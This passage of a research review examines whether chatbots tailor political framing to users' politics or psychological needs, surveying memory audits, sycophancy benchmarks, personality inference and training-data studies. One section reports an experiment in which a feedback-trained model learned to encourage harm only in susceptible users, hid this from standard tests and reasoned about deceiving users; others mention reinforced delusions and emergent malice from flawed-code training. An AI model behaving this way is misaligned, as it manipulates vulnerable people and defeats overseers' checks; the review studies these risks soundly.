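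The Michigan answer recommended the Democratic candidate, but the judges found outright recommendations in only 2 of 576 answers to voting-advice questions. Memory was on in both cases, though two cases are too few to show that memory was responsible. Even if memory made no difference, there would be about a one-in-four chance that both occurred with it on.

The researchers found no substantial differences in the sources that the answers cited or in their tone about the candidates. They conclude that the slant seems to come from what the answers emphasise. This is an inference by elimination, since the published results don't measure emphasis directly. Tameez (2026), in *What does ChatGPT say about the election?*, quotes the researchers as saying that answers with memory cited government websites slightly less often and were 3% shorter. If the conclusion about emphasis is right, users would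 have little chance of noticing the difference in framing that memory produces, because the sources and tone look the same.

These results are preliminary. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) repeated the figures in *What does ChatGPT say about the election?*, posted on 18 November 2026, and still warned that they may change. The group has announced a fuller report with more experiments, but it does not appear to have come out by early December. The participants may also differ from other ChatGPT users, because they agreed to install an extension that sent questions from their accounts.

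### Conversations that reveal a user's politics

Two weeks of everyday conversation may reveal very little about someone's politics. Jain and colleagues measured how well the models understood each user, so their study can show whether that matters. The 38 participants were students at American colleges, of whom 17 were liberal, 10 moderate and 11 conservative. They sent an average of 90 queries each to a chatbot based on GPT-4.1 Mini, on topics from coursework to travel plans.

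GPT-4.1 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 then wrote policy explanations on ten topics, once with the participant's conversations as context and once without. Participants saw both versions in random order and rated each from 1 (very unlike their own views) to 4 (very similar). The conversations alone made no significant difference to the ratings, with an estimated change of 0.18 points for Claude and −0.04 for GPT-4.1 Mini. Participants rated the two explanations differently in 48% of pairs, but they did not consistently rate the one written with their conversations as closer to their views.

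Perspective sycophancy rose only when a model could work out the user's politics. The researchers had each model guess the participant's political views, and the participant judged the guess. Claude's guesses were somewhat accurate for 45% of participants, and GPT-4.1 Mini's for 71%. Perspective sycophancy was about 0.40 points higher for Claude and 0.24 points higher for GPT-4.1 Mini when the guess was judged "very accurate" than when the model declined to guess.

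Some of this increase may come from how people use rating scales. A participant who rates the model's guess generously may also rate its explanations generously, and the regression has no separate term for that habit. The participant's own political leaning had no significant effect.

Agreement sycophancy, which the researchers tested in five models with the Reddit conflicts, followed a different pattern. Without context, the share of sycophantic answers ranged from 30% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 73% for GPT-4.1 Mini. The changes with different kinds of context were as follows, in percentage points:

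| Model | Unrelated conversations | The user's conversations | A memory profile of the user |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +9 | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | not reported as an increase | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | +5 | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | +15 | +25 | no significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | not reported as an increase | no significant change | no significant change |

Three models became more agreeable even when the added context was unrelated conversations from a public dataset, which contained nothing about the user. A longer context alone can therefore have this effect. The profiles were much shorter than the conversations but had a larger effect in three models. However, they came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and Jain and colleagues suggest that this instruction may matter more than the information about the user. They didn't test memory profiles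 on the political explanations, so the jump of 45 points isn't direct evidence about political framing.

### Saved opinions and custom instructions

*Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (Karadal and Keküllüoğlu, 2025) is a much smaller study, but it is more useful for seeing what a shift in emphasis looks like, which the Princeton figures don't show. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu gave GPT-4o four opinions typical of Republican voters or four typical of Democratic voters, on abortion, guns, vaccination and diversity programmes. They entered these through ChatGPT's memory in some accounts and through custom instructions in another, without ever naming a party or an ideology. They then asked eight questions on other subjects.

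Every version of ChatGPT answered yes when asked whether voter registration should be necessary in America but, as in the clinic case, the considerations differed by persona. With custom instructions, the answer for the Democratic persona stressed inclusion, while the one for the Republican persona stressed checking voters' identity and eligibility. With memory, only the answer for the Democratic persona mentioned problems with the current system.

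The differences were larger on broader questions. When ChatGPT used memory and was asked for three ways to improve America, it recommended better education to both personas but gave different reasons. It told the Republican persona that teaching national history and values would bridge divisions, and told the Democratic persona that education supports democracy and social mobility. With custom instructions, its advice to the Republican persona on improving the world included securing borders and supporting church programmes. Its answers on how climate change affects the world were nearly the same for everyone.

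The study can't show how much of this was due to the personas, because it has only one answer per condition for most questions. It measured the overlap between answers by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of distinct words that two answers share divided by the number that appear in either. Answers for the Republican and Democratic personas had an average overlap of 0.24 when both used memory. The Republican persona's answers using memory overlapped by 0.23 with its answers using custom instructions. So the method of supplying the opinions, or chance, changed the vocabulary as much as the user's politics did.

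Repeating the four statements up to ten times did not save any of them to memory, so Karadal and Keküllüoğlu had to discuss each topic with ChatGPT. Support for diversity programmes was then saved after a single message, but opposition to them was still not saved after 20 messages, during which ChatGPT argued against it. The researchers had to order ChatGPT to remember it. They used only one account for each persona, so the difference could be due to chance, and OpenAI has since changed the system. But if memory stores some political opinions more readily than others, models will have more information for personalising answers to some users than to others.

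The Algorithms+Elections Project cites a 2026 study by Chang and Chen as finding that personalisation affects a chatbot's responses even when the chatbot doesn't refer to it directly. A user therefore can't rule out that memory has shaped an answer just because the answer contains no personal details.

### Why field effects are smaller than laboratory ones

The laboratory and field studies use different scales, but they can be roughly compared by expressing each shift as a percentage of the full length of its scale. For the biographies in the experiment by Macmillan-Scott and colleagues, the shift towards one user is taken to be half the gap between liberal and conservative users.

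| Study | What the model had about the user | Type of answer | Movement towards the user |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Macmillan-Scott and colleagues | A stated ideology | Multiple choice | 8% to 19% |
| Jain and colleagues | Conversations that revealed the user's politics very accurately | Short explanation | 8% to 13% |
| Algorithms+Elections Project | Whatever was in the user's memory | Ordinary ChatGPT answer | about 1.4% |

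The effect in real accounts is several times smaller than the others, though the comparison is crude because the scales measure different things: support for a policy, closeness to the participant's own views, and partisan slant.

The most plausible reason is that the model often doesn't know the user's politics. The first two rows are fairly similar, which suggests that an inferred identity can matter about as much as a stated one if the inference is correct. In real accounts, the inference will often be wrong, or the model will have nothing to infer from. If memory moved the answers by 10% of the scale for one user in seven and had no effect on the others, the average would be the 1.4% that the audit found. This explanation remains a guess because the published results don't show how the effect was distributed.

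The type of question probably matters too. Survey items call for an opinion, and in multiple choice a slight inclination can be enough to change the option the model selects. The model has less freedom when a user asks where Ohio's candidates stand, because their records determine most of the answer. But writing in prose doesn't always reduce the effect. In an experiment by Macmillan-Scott and colleagues, loaded premises shifted written answers more than multiple-choice ones, though the experiment did not test the effect of stated ideology on written answers.

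Product safeguards are a third possible reason. ChatGPT almost never recommended a candidate in either memory setting, even when the user asked it to, so something in the model or the product seems to keep it from taking sides. Outside researchers can't switch that off to measure its effect. The results of Kirgis and colleagues are also a reason not to assume that a product always behaves better than the bare model.

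Laboratory researchers can also choose questions that are likely to produce a large effect. Hu, Long and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,700 questions for *OP-Bench*, a test of whether models with memory personalise too much. Models scored 26% to 61% lower with memory than without it. One set of questions contained exaggerated value claims that invited the model to take the user's side. On these, GPT-4o-mini's score for resisting fell from 83 out of 100 without memory to between 43 and 51 with it. These results show what can go wrong under pressure, but not how often it happens in normal use.

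Hu and colleagues also found that the memory systems often retrieved notes unrelated to the question, and that the models then gave each piece of remembered text more than twice as much attention as each piece of the question. This could explain how a note about volunteering at a shelter might influence an answer about something else, although commercial products may handle memory differently.

The audit could also underestimate personalisation. Its researchers wrote the questions, so participants didn't use their own loaded terms or premises. Even the answers without memory may have drawn on the user's name and location. The 0.12 figure is an estimate of what memory adds, and the total difference between the answers two people get when each asks in their own words could be larger.

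### What a small average can hide

An average shift of 0.1 points on a seven-point scale would be hard to notice in any one answer, but the Michigan answer moved by three points. The researchers chose that example for publication, and some of the movement may be random, so it is weak evidence of how common such cases are. It does show that some users could get very different answers even when the average shift is small. Movements towards and away from a user's party also cancel out in the average, which would hide any accounts where memory moves answers away from the user's party.

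Small shifts could also matter because many people are involved. In surveys cited by the Algorithms+Elections Project, between 8% and 40% of American adults said they had used AI for election information, depending on how the question was worded. If memory shifts answers in the same direction each time, someone who asks many questions will also see a more consistent pattern than a single answer would suggest.

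The audit's judges also scored answers only on a scale from Democratic to Republican, so they might have given the three clinic answers the same score, as a test of stance would. A small difference in partisan slant therefore doesn't show that the difference in framing is small.

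## Do models fit a worldview to a user's psychological needs?

Chat histories often reveal more about people's health and worries than about their politics. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* analysed 179,057 ChatGPT conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and found personal health information in 21% of them. A model might therefore adapt its answers without information about how someone votes. It could infer that a user is frightened, lonely or competitive, and reply with the worldview that such a person finds most satisfying. *AI Already Knows Us Too Well* (Nautilus, 2025), an opinion piece by an AI ethicist, similarly argues that chatbots lead users with similar personalities to similar conclusions, possibly including whom to support for president. Its main evidence is transcripts that worried users emailed to the writer, so it is better read as a hypothesis than as a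 finding.

To fit a worldview to a user's psychological needs, a model has to infer those needs from conversation, adjust its moral vocabulary to the user, and choose that vocabulary because of the needs. Researchers have studied the first two steps in some detail, but they have hardly tested whether models choose their vocabulary because of a user's needs.

### Why needs and worldviews might go together

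In *Political Conservatism as Motivated Social Cognition*, Jost, Glaser and colleagues (2003) combined results from 88 samples in 12 countries and found that people with conservative views tended to be less tolerant of ambiguity, more anxious about death and more in need of order and definite answers. The average correlation with needs for order, structure and closure was 0.26, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Jost later grouped the relevant needs into certainty, safety and belonging. On this account, people adopt an ideology partly because it makes the world predictable, makes dangers feel manageable and gives them something to share with those around them.

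The main objection is that the same need can lead to different politics. In *Do Needs for Security and Certainty Predict Cultural and Economic Conservatism?*, Malka, Soto and colleagues (2014) examined survey data from 51 nations. People who valued security, conformity and tradition were reliably more conservative on cultural issues but, on average, further left on economic ones. In *Revisiting the Rigidity-of-the-Right Hypothesis*, Costello, Bowes and colleagues (2023) reviewed a much larger literature and found a similar split. Rigid thinking was associated with social conservatism, but its association with economic conservatism was small, inconsistent and not significant outside the United States. They also concluded that earlier research had overestimated the link between rigidity and conservatism, partly because some measures of rigidity contained political content.

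*A Dual-Process Cognitive-Motivational Theory of Ideology and Prejudice* (Duckitt, 2001) links two worldviews to two ideological attitudes. People who see the world as dangerous tend towards right-wing authoritarianism, which favours obedience, tradition and harsh treatment of rule-breakers. Those who see it as a ruthless competition tend towards social dominance orientation, a preference for some groups ranking above others. One problem is that scales of authoritarianism and of belief in a dangerous world both contain statements about society falling into ruin, so part of the correlation between them comes from asking nearly the same question twice. The correlation also can't show which came first, since authoritarian politics may lead someone to see danger everywhere.

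In the clinic case, the hierarchy answer combines Duckitt's two routes. Its point about officials keeping control should appeal to someone who feels threatened, and its point about the standing of long-time residents should appeal to someone competitive. If Malka and colleagues are right, a frightened user might be just as receptive to an argument for more public healthcare. Even perfect information about a user's needs would therefore be only a rough guide to which worldview would suit them.

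Moral reframing means arguing for a policy in the audience's own moral terms. It depends on the audience's values, which are easier to observe than their psychological needs. In *From Gulf to Bridge*, Feinberg and Willer (2015) showed conservatives an argument for same-sex marriage that described gay couples as proud and patriotic Americans. They showed liberals an argument for military spending that presented the armed forces as a way for poor recruits to overcome inequality. Both arguments won more support from their audiences than arguments made in the other side's moral terms, but this doesn't show how far tailored messages change minds in general. People rarely argue this way unprompted. When asked to persuade their political opponents, only 9% of liberals and 8% of conservatives appealed to the opponents' values.

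### Can a model infer personality or distress?

Most studies of inference use the Big Five, a standard set of personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency towards anxiety and low mood). In *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users*, Peters and Matz (2023) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 estimate these traits from people's Facebook posts, without giving the models any examples. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions*, Peters and Cerf (2024) used live chats with a GPT-4 bot instead. In *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025) used interviews in which 555 American adults talked about recent emotional and social experiences. All three studies compared the models' estimates with people's scores on questionnaires that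 measure the traits.

| Study | What the model had to go on | Correlation with the questionnaire |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Peters and Cerf | A chat in which the bot tried to draw out personality | 0.44 on average |
| Peters and Matz | Facebook posts | 0.29 on average |
| Zhu and colleagues | Interview transcripts | 0.27 at most, for any question |
| Peters and Cerf | A more natural chat | 0.22 on average |
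| Peters and Cerf | A chat with an ordinary helpful assistant | 0.12 on average |

The square of a correlation is the share of the variation that the estimate accounts for, which is about 20% when the bot tries to learn about someone's personality and just over 1% when it behaves like an ordinary assistant. The last row is the closest to everyday use, although a real account may contain hundreds of conversations. *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?* (Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey, 2026) analysed the real ChatGPT histories of 668 people. *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds* (Desmarais, 2026) reports accuracy of up to 60% for traits such as agreeableness and emotional stability. This percentage depends on how many categories the model chooses from, so it can't be compared directly with the correlations.

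A model that infers personality poorly can still tailor its answers systematically. When Zhu and colleagues ran the same interviews through a model three times, it gave nearly the same personality scores each time, even though those scores were only weakly related to the participants' own. A product that worked this way could consistently treat someone as anxious when they aren't.

Distress is easier to detect than personality because people often say they are distressed. In the most extreme case reported in *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026), a model correctly inferred 15 of 21 personal attributes, some of them clinical, from a single conversation about mental health. According to *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, ChatGPT's memory records temporary symptoms as lasting diagnostic traits, so a user who had one bad month might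 keep getting answers written for someone with an anxiety disorder.

How much people vary from one situation to another is hard to measure. In *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026) used three Reddit posts from each of 1,667 people and estimated that 74% of the variation in the psychology they expressed was within the same person. I would not put much weight on this number, because it includes measurement error and the two methods of reading a trait from a post barely agreed, with an average correlation of 0.06. Harry and colleagues also acknowledge that sampling error inflates the 26% share between people. The average of three random scores has a third of the variance of a single score, and (1/3) / (1/3 + 1) is 25%, so an uncorrected estimate could produce almost the same split even if the scores measured nothing stable about anyone.

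Models also respond to some traits much more than to others. *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026) rated, on a five-point scale, how well systems adapted to simulated users' personalities. Telling the system the user's trait raised the score by 2.72 points for extraverts and 1.52 for neurotic users, but by at most 0.35 for introverted, emotionally stable or closed-minded ones. Inferring the trait from the conversation achieved about 40% of the overall gain. The researchers conclude that systems mainly mirror visible emotion and energy. A reserved person with a strong need for certainty might get no adaptation.

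### Does the moral vocabulary follow the user?

Simmons (2022), in *Moral Mimicry*, tested whether a political identity changes the moral language a model uses. He took 3,000 short descriptions of everyday behaviour and asked for arguments, both "as a liberal" and "as a conservative", that each action was moral and that it was immoral. Because the prompt fixed the side to argue, any difference between the liberal and conservative texts was a difference in framing. Few of the experiments on stated ideology separate framing from the side argued so cleanly.

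To measure the difference, Simmons counted words that dictionaries associate with each of the five moral foundations. If $w_f$ is a text's score for foundation $f$, that foundation's share of the moral language is

$$P(f) = \frac{w_f}{\sum_g w_g}$$

where the sum runs over all five foundations. The effect of identity is the share in the liberal text minus the share in the conservative one. Moral foundations theory predicts a positive difference for care and fairness and a negative one for loyalty, authority and purity. Across four models and three dictionaries, 49 of the 60 differences went in the predicted direction, and the 11 exceptions were all smaller than one percentage point. Larger models generally showed stronger effects, though the relationship was weak among the GPT-3 models.

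However, the phrase "as a liberal" describes the speaker, not the reader of the answer. Simmons distinguishes moral mimicry from sycophancy, which is a response to a user's views. Later work sometimes blurs this distinction. For example, *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites the experiment as evidence that models adapt their justifications to the perceived identity of whoever writes the prompt, whereas Simmons found that models can write in either moral vocabulary on request.

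Most follow-up studies also assign the identity or values to the model rather than the user. *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2023) used prompts to give models the moral profile of a known political ideology, or a strong emphasis on one moral foundation. In a donation task, models that prioritised avoiding harm gave 39% less than those that prioritised loyalty, so the prompts affected more than word choice. *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates* (2026) sets a model's moral values and measures how its political position changes. In *Political Bias in LLMs* (2025), however, open models with political personas gave inconsistent answers when they repeated a moral foundations questionnaire.

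Karadal and Keküllüoğlu's small experiment is more relevant here because the political opinions in it belonged to the user. ChatGPT gave the two personas different reasons for the same advice, but the researchers did not measure moral vocabulary. Models can clearly change their moral vocabulary, but it is less clear how often they do so because of who the user is.

### A model that learned to single out susceptible users

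People seem to like a model that resembles them. In *Affiliation in human-AI interactions is based on shared psychological traits*, Castiello, Pitliya and colleagues ran three experiments, each with 100 participants, in which people chatted with two versions of GPT-4 or GPT-4.1. Anxious participants felt closer to the version that wrote like an anxious person, and in the last experiment participants felt closer to a version with their own personality than to one with the opposite personality. The researchers wrote the prompts that made the model match, so this is evidence about what people prefer, not about what models do by default. But it suggests that a model trained to please its users might benefit from matching them.

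In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues showed how such training can go wrong. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-trained model, and trained it repeatedly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about an urge to do something harmful, such as taking drugs. Most of them rated good advice highly, but a few gave a thumbs-up when the chatbot encouraged the urge. A short background text hinted at which kind of user the model was talking to, for example by describing the person as gullible or independent.

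Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to give it to them and to answer everyone else appropriately. The effect also appeared when the users' background texts differed in ways other than the word "gullible". The model needs only a cue that predicts approval and doesn't have to understand what the user lacks or wants. Ordinary tests for sycophancy and toxicity didn't detect the change. Adding safety data to the training improved the test scores but had little effect on the harmful answers in this setting.

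Williams and colleagues also trained a model on political questions, and it came to agree strongly with even extreme views. However, they didn't divide those users by susceptibility. They therefore showed a model targeting vulnerable users in one setting and agreeing with users' political views in another, but did not show a model aiming a political narrative at a user's vulnerability. The experiment also used no real users, and the model is now old.

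### What later work found in ordinary models

Later studies have looked for similar differences in models that were not trained to produce them. *The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement* (2026) scored each answer in 324 conversations with six commercial models by how strongly it endorsed a premature decision. The average rose from 18.6 out of 100 for a neutral user to 31.5 for a distressed one. The study used only three scenarios, and 31.5 is still closer to caution than to endorsement.

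*Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (Li, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative experiment, because the experiment changes only the user's emotion. Seven models first commented on 200 Reddit posts about personal conflicts as if a third party had written them. They then answered the same posts as messages from a user, either with no further information or with a system prompt note about the user's recent mood. In one post, a juror had recognised the defendant as someone who used to treat him badly, kept quiet about it and pushed for a conviction. One model called this highly unethical when the juror was presented as a stranger, but told a user who had been feeling sad that it was natural to have feelings about the outcome.

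Without any information about the user's mood, the models withheld between 28% and 46% of their critical judgements when they spoke to the user directly. A note about loneliness raised this share by 12.9 percentage points on average, a note about distress by 10.3, and a note about joy by 7.8. A joyful user has no obvious need for comfort, yet the note about joy had more than half the effect of the note about loneliness. This suggests that models become more lenient whenever the context mentions feelings.

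Li and colleagues repeated the test with 400 posts that stated unpopular opinions. Negative emotions generally made models less likely to shift from partial to full agreement, and often led them to take no position. This counts against the hypothesis that models offer unhappy users a congenial worldview, since that would have produced more agreement. For GPT-4o, distress increased the share of disagreements that turned into non-answers by 57.9 points. Some of these answers changed the framing by moving the discussion to a broader and less contentious theme, but they moved away from the user's view without offering another one.

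The effect also depends on whether the emotion is described in the system prompt or mentioned by the user. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed little when the system prompt described the user's mood, but it withheld 16 points more of its criticism when users mentioned their distress earlier in the conversation. A test that uses only stored notes could therefore miss much of the adaptation within a chat.

Evidence from real conversations is mixed. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 47,000 turns between users and GPT-4.1, Character.AI or Replika, and estimated how likely each system was to respond in a given way to each type of message. Participants had also filled in questionnaires on depression, anxiety and loneliness. When users described distress over outside events, GPT-4.1 was 27 points less likely to ask a follow-up question if they had high scores. Replika,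 by contrast, was 26 points more likely to ask high-scoring users a question about inner distress and 13 points less likely to agree with their beliefs.

Chu and colleagues treat these comparisons as exploratory because some of the groups were small. The high-scoring users may also have written different messages, and the model may have responded to those without inferring any general vulnerability. For Character.AI and Replika, the topic of conversation mattered more than who the user was.

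Harry and colleagues report the most direct evidence against the hypothesis. They gave three models 127 questions about values and personal dilemmas, each with one of six psychological profiles, such as an anxious person who wants reassurance or an ambitious one who wants action. Adding any profile changed the answers, but the choice of profile made little further difference. Their conclusion that models don't adapt to psychological states is too strong, because the difference between profiles only just missed statistical significance (p = 0.054). Their measure, the overall similarity in meaning between answers, may also miss a change in moral emphasis between two answers to the same question. A model could also read a profile as a role to play instead of a description of the user.

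The studies since 2024 have found that emotional cues change how critical or inquisitive an answer is and how readily it takes a position, but they have not reproduced the sharp targeting of the Williams experiment in ordinary models. None of them shows that models talk more about order to frightened users or more about rank to competitive users.

### Reinforced delusions

Reports of chatbots reinforcing delusions contain the clearest examples of stories that seem to fit a user's psychological needs. *They Asked an A.I. Chatbot Questions. The Answers Sent Them Spiraling* (Hill, 2025) described a New York accountant who was emotionally fragile after a break-up and wanted his life to amount to more. He asked ChatGPT about the theory that reality is a simulation. ChatGPT eventually told him that he was one of a few souls placed inside false systems to wake them from within, a story that seems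 to fit his wish for a more significant life very closely.

But he had brought up the simulation himself, and ChatGPT may have extended his idea one message at a time without using any information about the break-up. To show that his psychological need mattered, we would have to compare its answers to him with its answers to people who asked the same thing out of curiosity. Reports like this usually begin with someone who came to harm, so they leave out that comparison. They show that a chatbot can build a flattering narrative around a vulnerable person, but not that it selected the narrative because the person was vulnerable.

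### Tailoring does not require intention

The model in the Williams experiment treated vulnerable users differently from others. When the researchers had it write out its reasoning before answering, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, and quite often it expressed a willingness to deceive people for their own benefit. Williams and colleagues are cautious about reading this as intent to manipulate, because earlier research had found that written reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its answer. They suggest that training had pushed the model towards justifying whatever earned a reward, much as people rationalise what they already want to do.

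An answer is tailored if it would have been different for another user. This can happen because frightened people and talk of order often appear together in the training text, or because similar users gave more approval to a certain kind of answer. It could also happen because the model represents the user's weakness and uses it to reach a goal. Only this last cause resembles an intention. The user sees the same framing in all three cases, so the answers alone are not enough to distinguish this cause from the others.

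### A direct test

The missing experiment would vary a user's need while keeping their stated politics the same, then measure the moral framing of a political answer. Existing methods would be enough. A system prompt could describe the user as liberal, conservative or moderate and add a short note about their situation. An afraid user might be waiting for biopsy results, a competitive one might be up against three colleagues for one promotion, and a lonely one might have just moved to a city where they know nobody. The experiment should also include a calm user and a happy one. The notes must not hint at politics. A burglary would be a poor choice, for example, because crime is a political topic. Before the experiment, people would guess each user's party from the note alone, and the researchers would replace any note that shifted the guesses.

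The model would then write an argument for opening the clinics, with the side fixed as in Simmons's design. A further control is necessary because a note about fear might put words about danger into the answer whoever the fear belongs to. Half of the notes would therefore describe the user's neighbour instead. If $F$ is the share of an answer's moral language that concerns authority, the effect of the user's own fear is

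$$D = (F_{\text{user afraid}} - F_{\text{user calm}}) - (F_{\text{neighbour afraid}} - F_{\text{neighbour calm}})$$

Suppose authority makes up 30% of the moral language in answers to an afraid user and 20% in answers to a calm one. When the notes are about the neighbour instead, suppose it makes up 23% if the neighbour is afraid and 20% if the neighbour is calm. Then $D$ is 10 minus 3, or 7 percentage points. The researchers would calculate $D$ separately for liberal, conservative and moderate users, with many answers per condition.

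A positive $D$ in all three groups would mean that the user's fear affects the framing independently of their stated politics. The results would support Duckitt's model in particular if the afraid user got more language about order and the competitive user got more about rank. If the happy user's answers shifted like the afraid user's, the cause would more likely be emotional context in general, as in much of what Li and colleagues found. If the notes about fear, loneliness and competition all led to more language about care, the simplest explanation would be that the model was giving sympathetic answers.

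## Where in training do these patterns come from?

A language model starts out as random numbers, so if it answers a conservative and a liberal differently, something in its training must have made that possible. The difference could come from pretraining or from either of the two main parts of post-training: supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate sample answers, and later training on judgements of which answers are better. The context that comes with a question also contributes.

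### Predicting text means guessing who wrote it

People who share a worldview tend to use the same vocabulary, write in the same places and address readers who already agree with them. A model therefore predicts the next word better if it uses the preceding text to infer who is writing and for whom.

Suppose that a model's training text on immigration comes in equal parts from a forum about border security and a newsletter for migrant charities. The phrase "illegal immigrants" appears in 80% of the forum's posts and 10% of the newsletter's articles, and "undocumented migrants" appears in 10% and 80%. After using either phrase, 60% of the forum's posts go on to mention law-breaking, compared with 15% of the newsletter's articles. (All of these numbers are invented.) The best prediction averages over the possible sources $s$:

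$$P(\text{law-breaking} \mid \text{phrase}) = \sum_s P(\text{law-breaking} \mid s)\,P(s \mid \text{phrase})$$

After "illegal immigrants", the probability that the text comes from the forum is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1), or about 0.89. The probability that law-breaking comes up is then 0.89 × 0.60 + 0.11 × 0.15, or about 55%. After "undocumented migrants", the same calculation gives 20%. The choice of term changes what the model is likely to write about, even though the model has had no training to please anybody. The real contrast may be weaker, since Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found that contested terms had less effect on immigration than on any other topic.

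Pretraining teaches a model which replies go with which posts, which explains why its text would vary with the writer but not why it would agree with the writer. A likely reply to a post about illegal immigrants might be an angry rebuttal, and likely replies differ between a partisan forum and a debating site. To explain mirroring, we have to assume either that most exchanges in the training text are between like-minded people or that later training favours sympathetic replies.

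The language of a question is also a cue about its likely audience. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) had 19 models describe 3,991 political figures in up to six languages. Each model then rated how favourable its own description was. The same model's ratings differed between languages. In Chinese, for example, models were relatively positive about figures with pro-China positions, and in Russian they were more critical of the West. This fits the idea that a model writes for the people who usually read a language. But the researchers also translated the rating question, so the language may have affected the ratings as well as the descriptions.

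### The persona selection model

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic use text prediction to explain how finished assistants behave, an idea they present as a synthesis of earlier proposals. On their account, a model learns in pretraining to simulate many characters, or personas, because predicting a novel or a forum thread requires some representation of what the people in it believe and want. Post-training then refines one of these characters, the Assistant, and users mostly interact with that character.

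The evidence Marks and colleagues give includes some odd results from fine-tuning. When researchers train a model to put security flaws into code that should be safe, it may also start to express a wish to harm people. This doesn't happen if the training prompts explicitly ask for flawed code. They explain that adding flaws secretly suggests a malicious character, while adding them on request suggests only a helpful one. They also cite Lu and colleagues, who found a direction in models' internal activity that separates Assistant-like characters from others. This direction exists before post-training, and emotional conversations can move a model away from the Assistant end of it.

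If an emotional conversation can shift the character, a user's political vocabulary might too. When someone writes like a member of the border-security forum, the model could answer like a helpful expert who would post there. This is an extrapolation, since neither the coding results nor the work on the Assistant direction concerns politics.

Marks and colleagues also describe a possibility they call a router. A model trained to keep users engaged could learn to choose whichever persona best engages the current user. Each persona might be sincere in its own terms, and none would need to have engagement as a goal, but the system as a whole would be tailoring its worldview to the audience. Marks and colleagues don't claim that current models work this way, and they are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the persona selection model explains. Their account is also hard to test on this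 question, because one can imagine a character who changes its framing for each user as easily as one who keeps the same framing for everyone.

### How political is the training data?

In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) continued the pretraining of two small models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning text from news sites or Reddit. The models' political leanings generally shifted towards those of the text. Most shifts were small, but in the most extreme case, left-leaning Reddit posts moved RoBERTa's score on social issues from 2.97 to −3.03, on a scale from −10 (liberal) to 10 (conservative). Both models are primitive by current standards, but because the versions of each model had the same starting point, the text must have caused the differences between them.

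In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled documents from six datasets that developers used to train three open models. They had two language models classify the documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

| Dataset | Use | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dolma 3 | Pretraining of OLMo 3 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
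| Dolmino 3 | Late pretraining of OLMo 3 | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Pretraining of Falcon 2 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pretraining of Pythia | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Dolci-Instruct-SFT | Supervised fine-tuning of OLMo 3 | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Dolci-Instruct-DPO | Preference training of OLMo 3 | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

Post-training data contains less political content than pretraining data, but that content is more one-sided. The classifier missed left-leaning documents more often than right-leaning ones, so the true ratios of left-leaning to right-leaning documents may be higher.

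Ceron and colleagues then compared the models' positions with those of their training data on eight policy issues, such as migration and welfare. They scored a dataset's position on each issue as the number of documents in favour minus the number against, divided by their total. They took each model's positions from its answers to 239 statements from European voting-advice websites. The average correlation between a model's positions and those of its training data was 0.88, and for OLMo 3 it was already above 0.9 before post-training.

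Ceron and colleagues point out that a correlation doesn't establish a cause. The four pretraining datasets also correlate with each other at 0.96 on average, so a model's positions would probably match a dataset it wasn't trained on almost as well as its own. The results show that the data and the models lean the same way, but not that a model got its lean from its particular data.

A left-leaning dataset might explain why models lean left by default. The study can't show why they give a different answer to a conservative, because it counted positions without recording who was addressing whom. But right-leaning documents make up under half a percent of OLMo 3's fine-tuning and preference data. If a model trained on similar data can write fluently for conservatives, as most of the models in the experiments with stated ideology could, it probably learned to do so in pretraining.

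### What human raters reward

The usual explanation for sycophancy is that people like answers that agree with them, and that developers train models on what people like. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, provided the best-known early evidence. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which crdworkers had chosen the better answer in each pair. GPT-4 compared the answers in every pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and whether the answer matched the user's beliefs. A regression then estimated how much each feature contributed to the choice:

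$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\left(\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i\right)$$

Here $\phi_i$ is 1 if answer A has more of feature $i$, −1 if B has more and 0 if they are equal. The weight $\alpha_i$ is the feature's importance, and $\sigma$ converts the sum into a probability. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. But no single feature changed the probability by more than about six percentage points, and raters also rewarded truthfulness.

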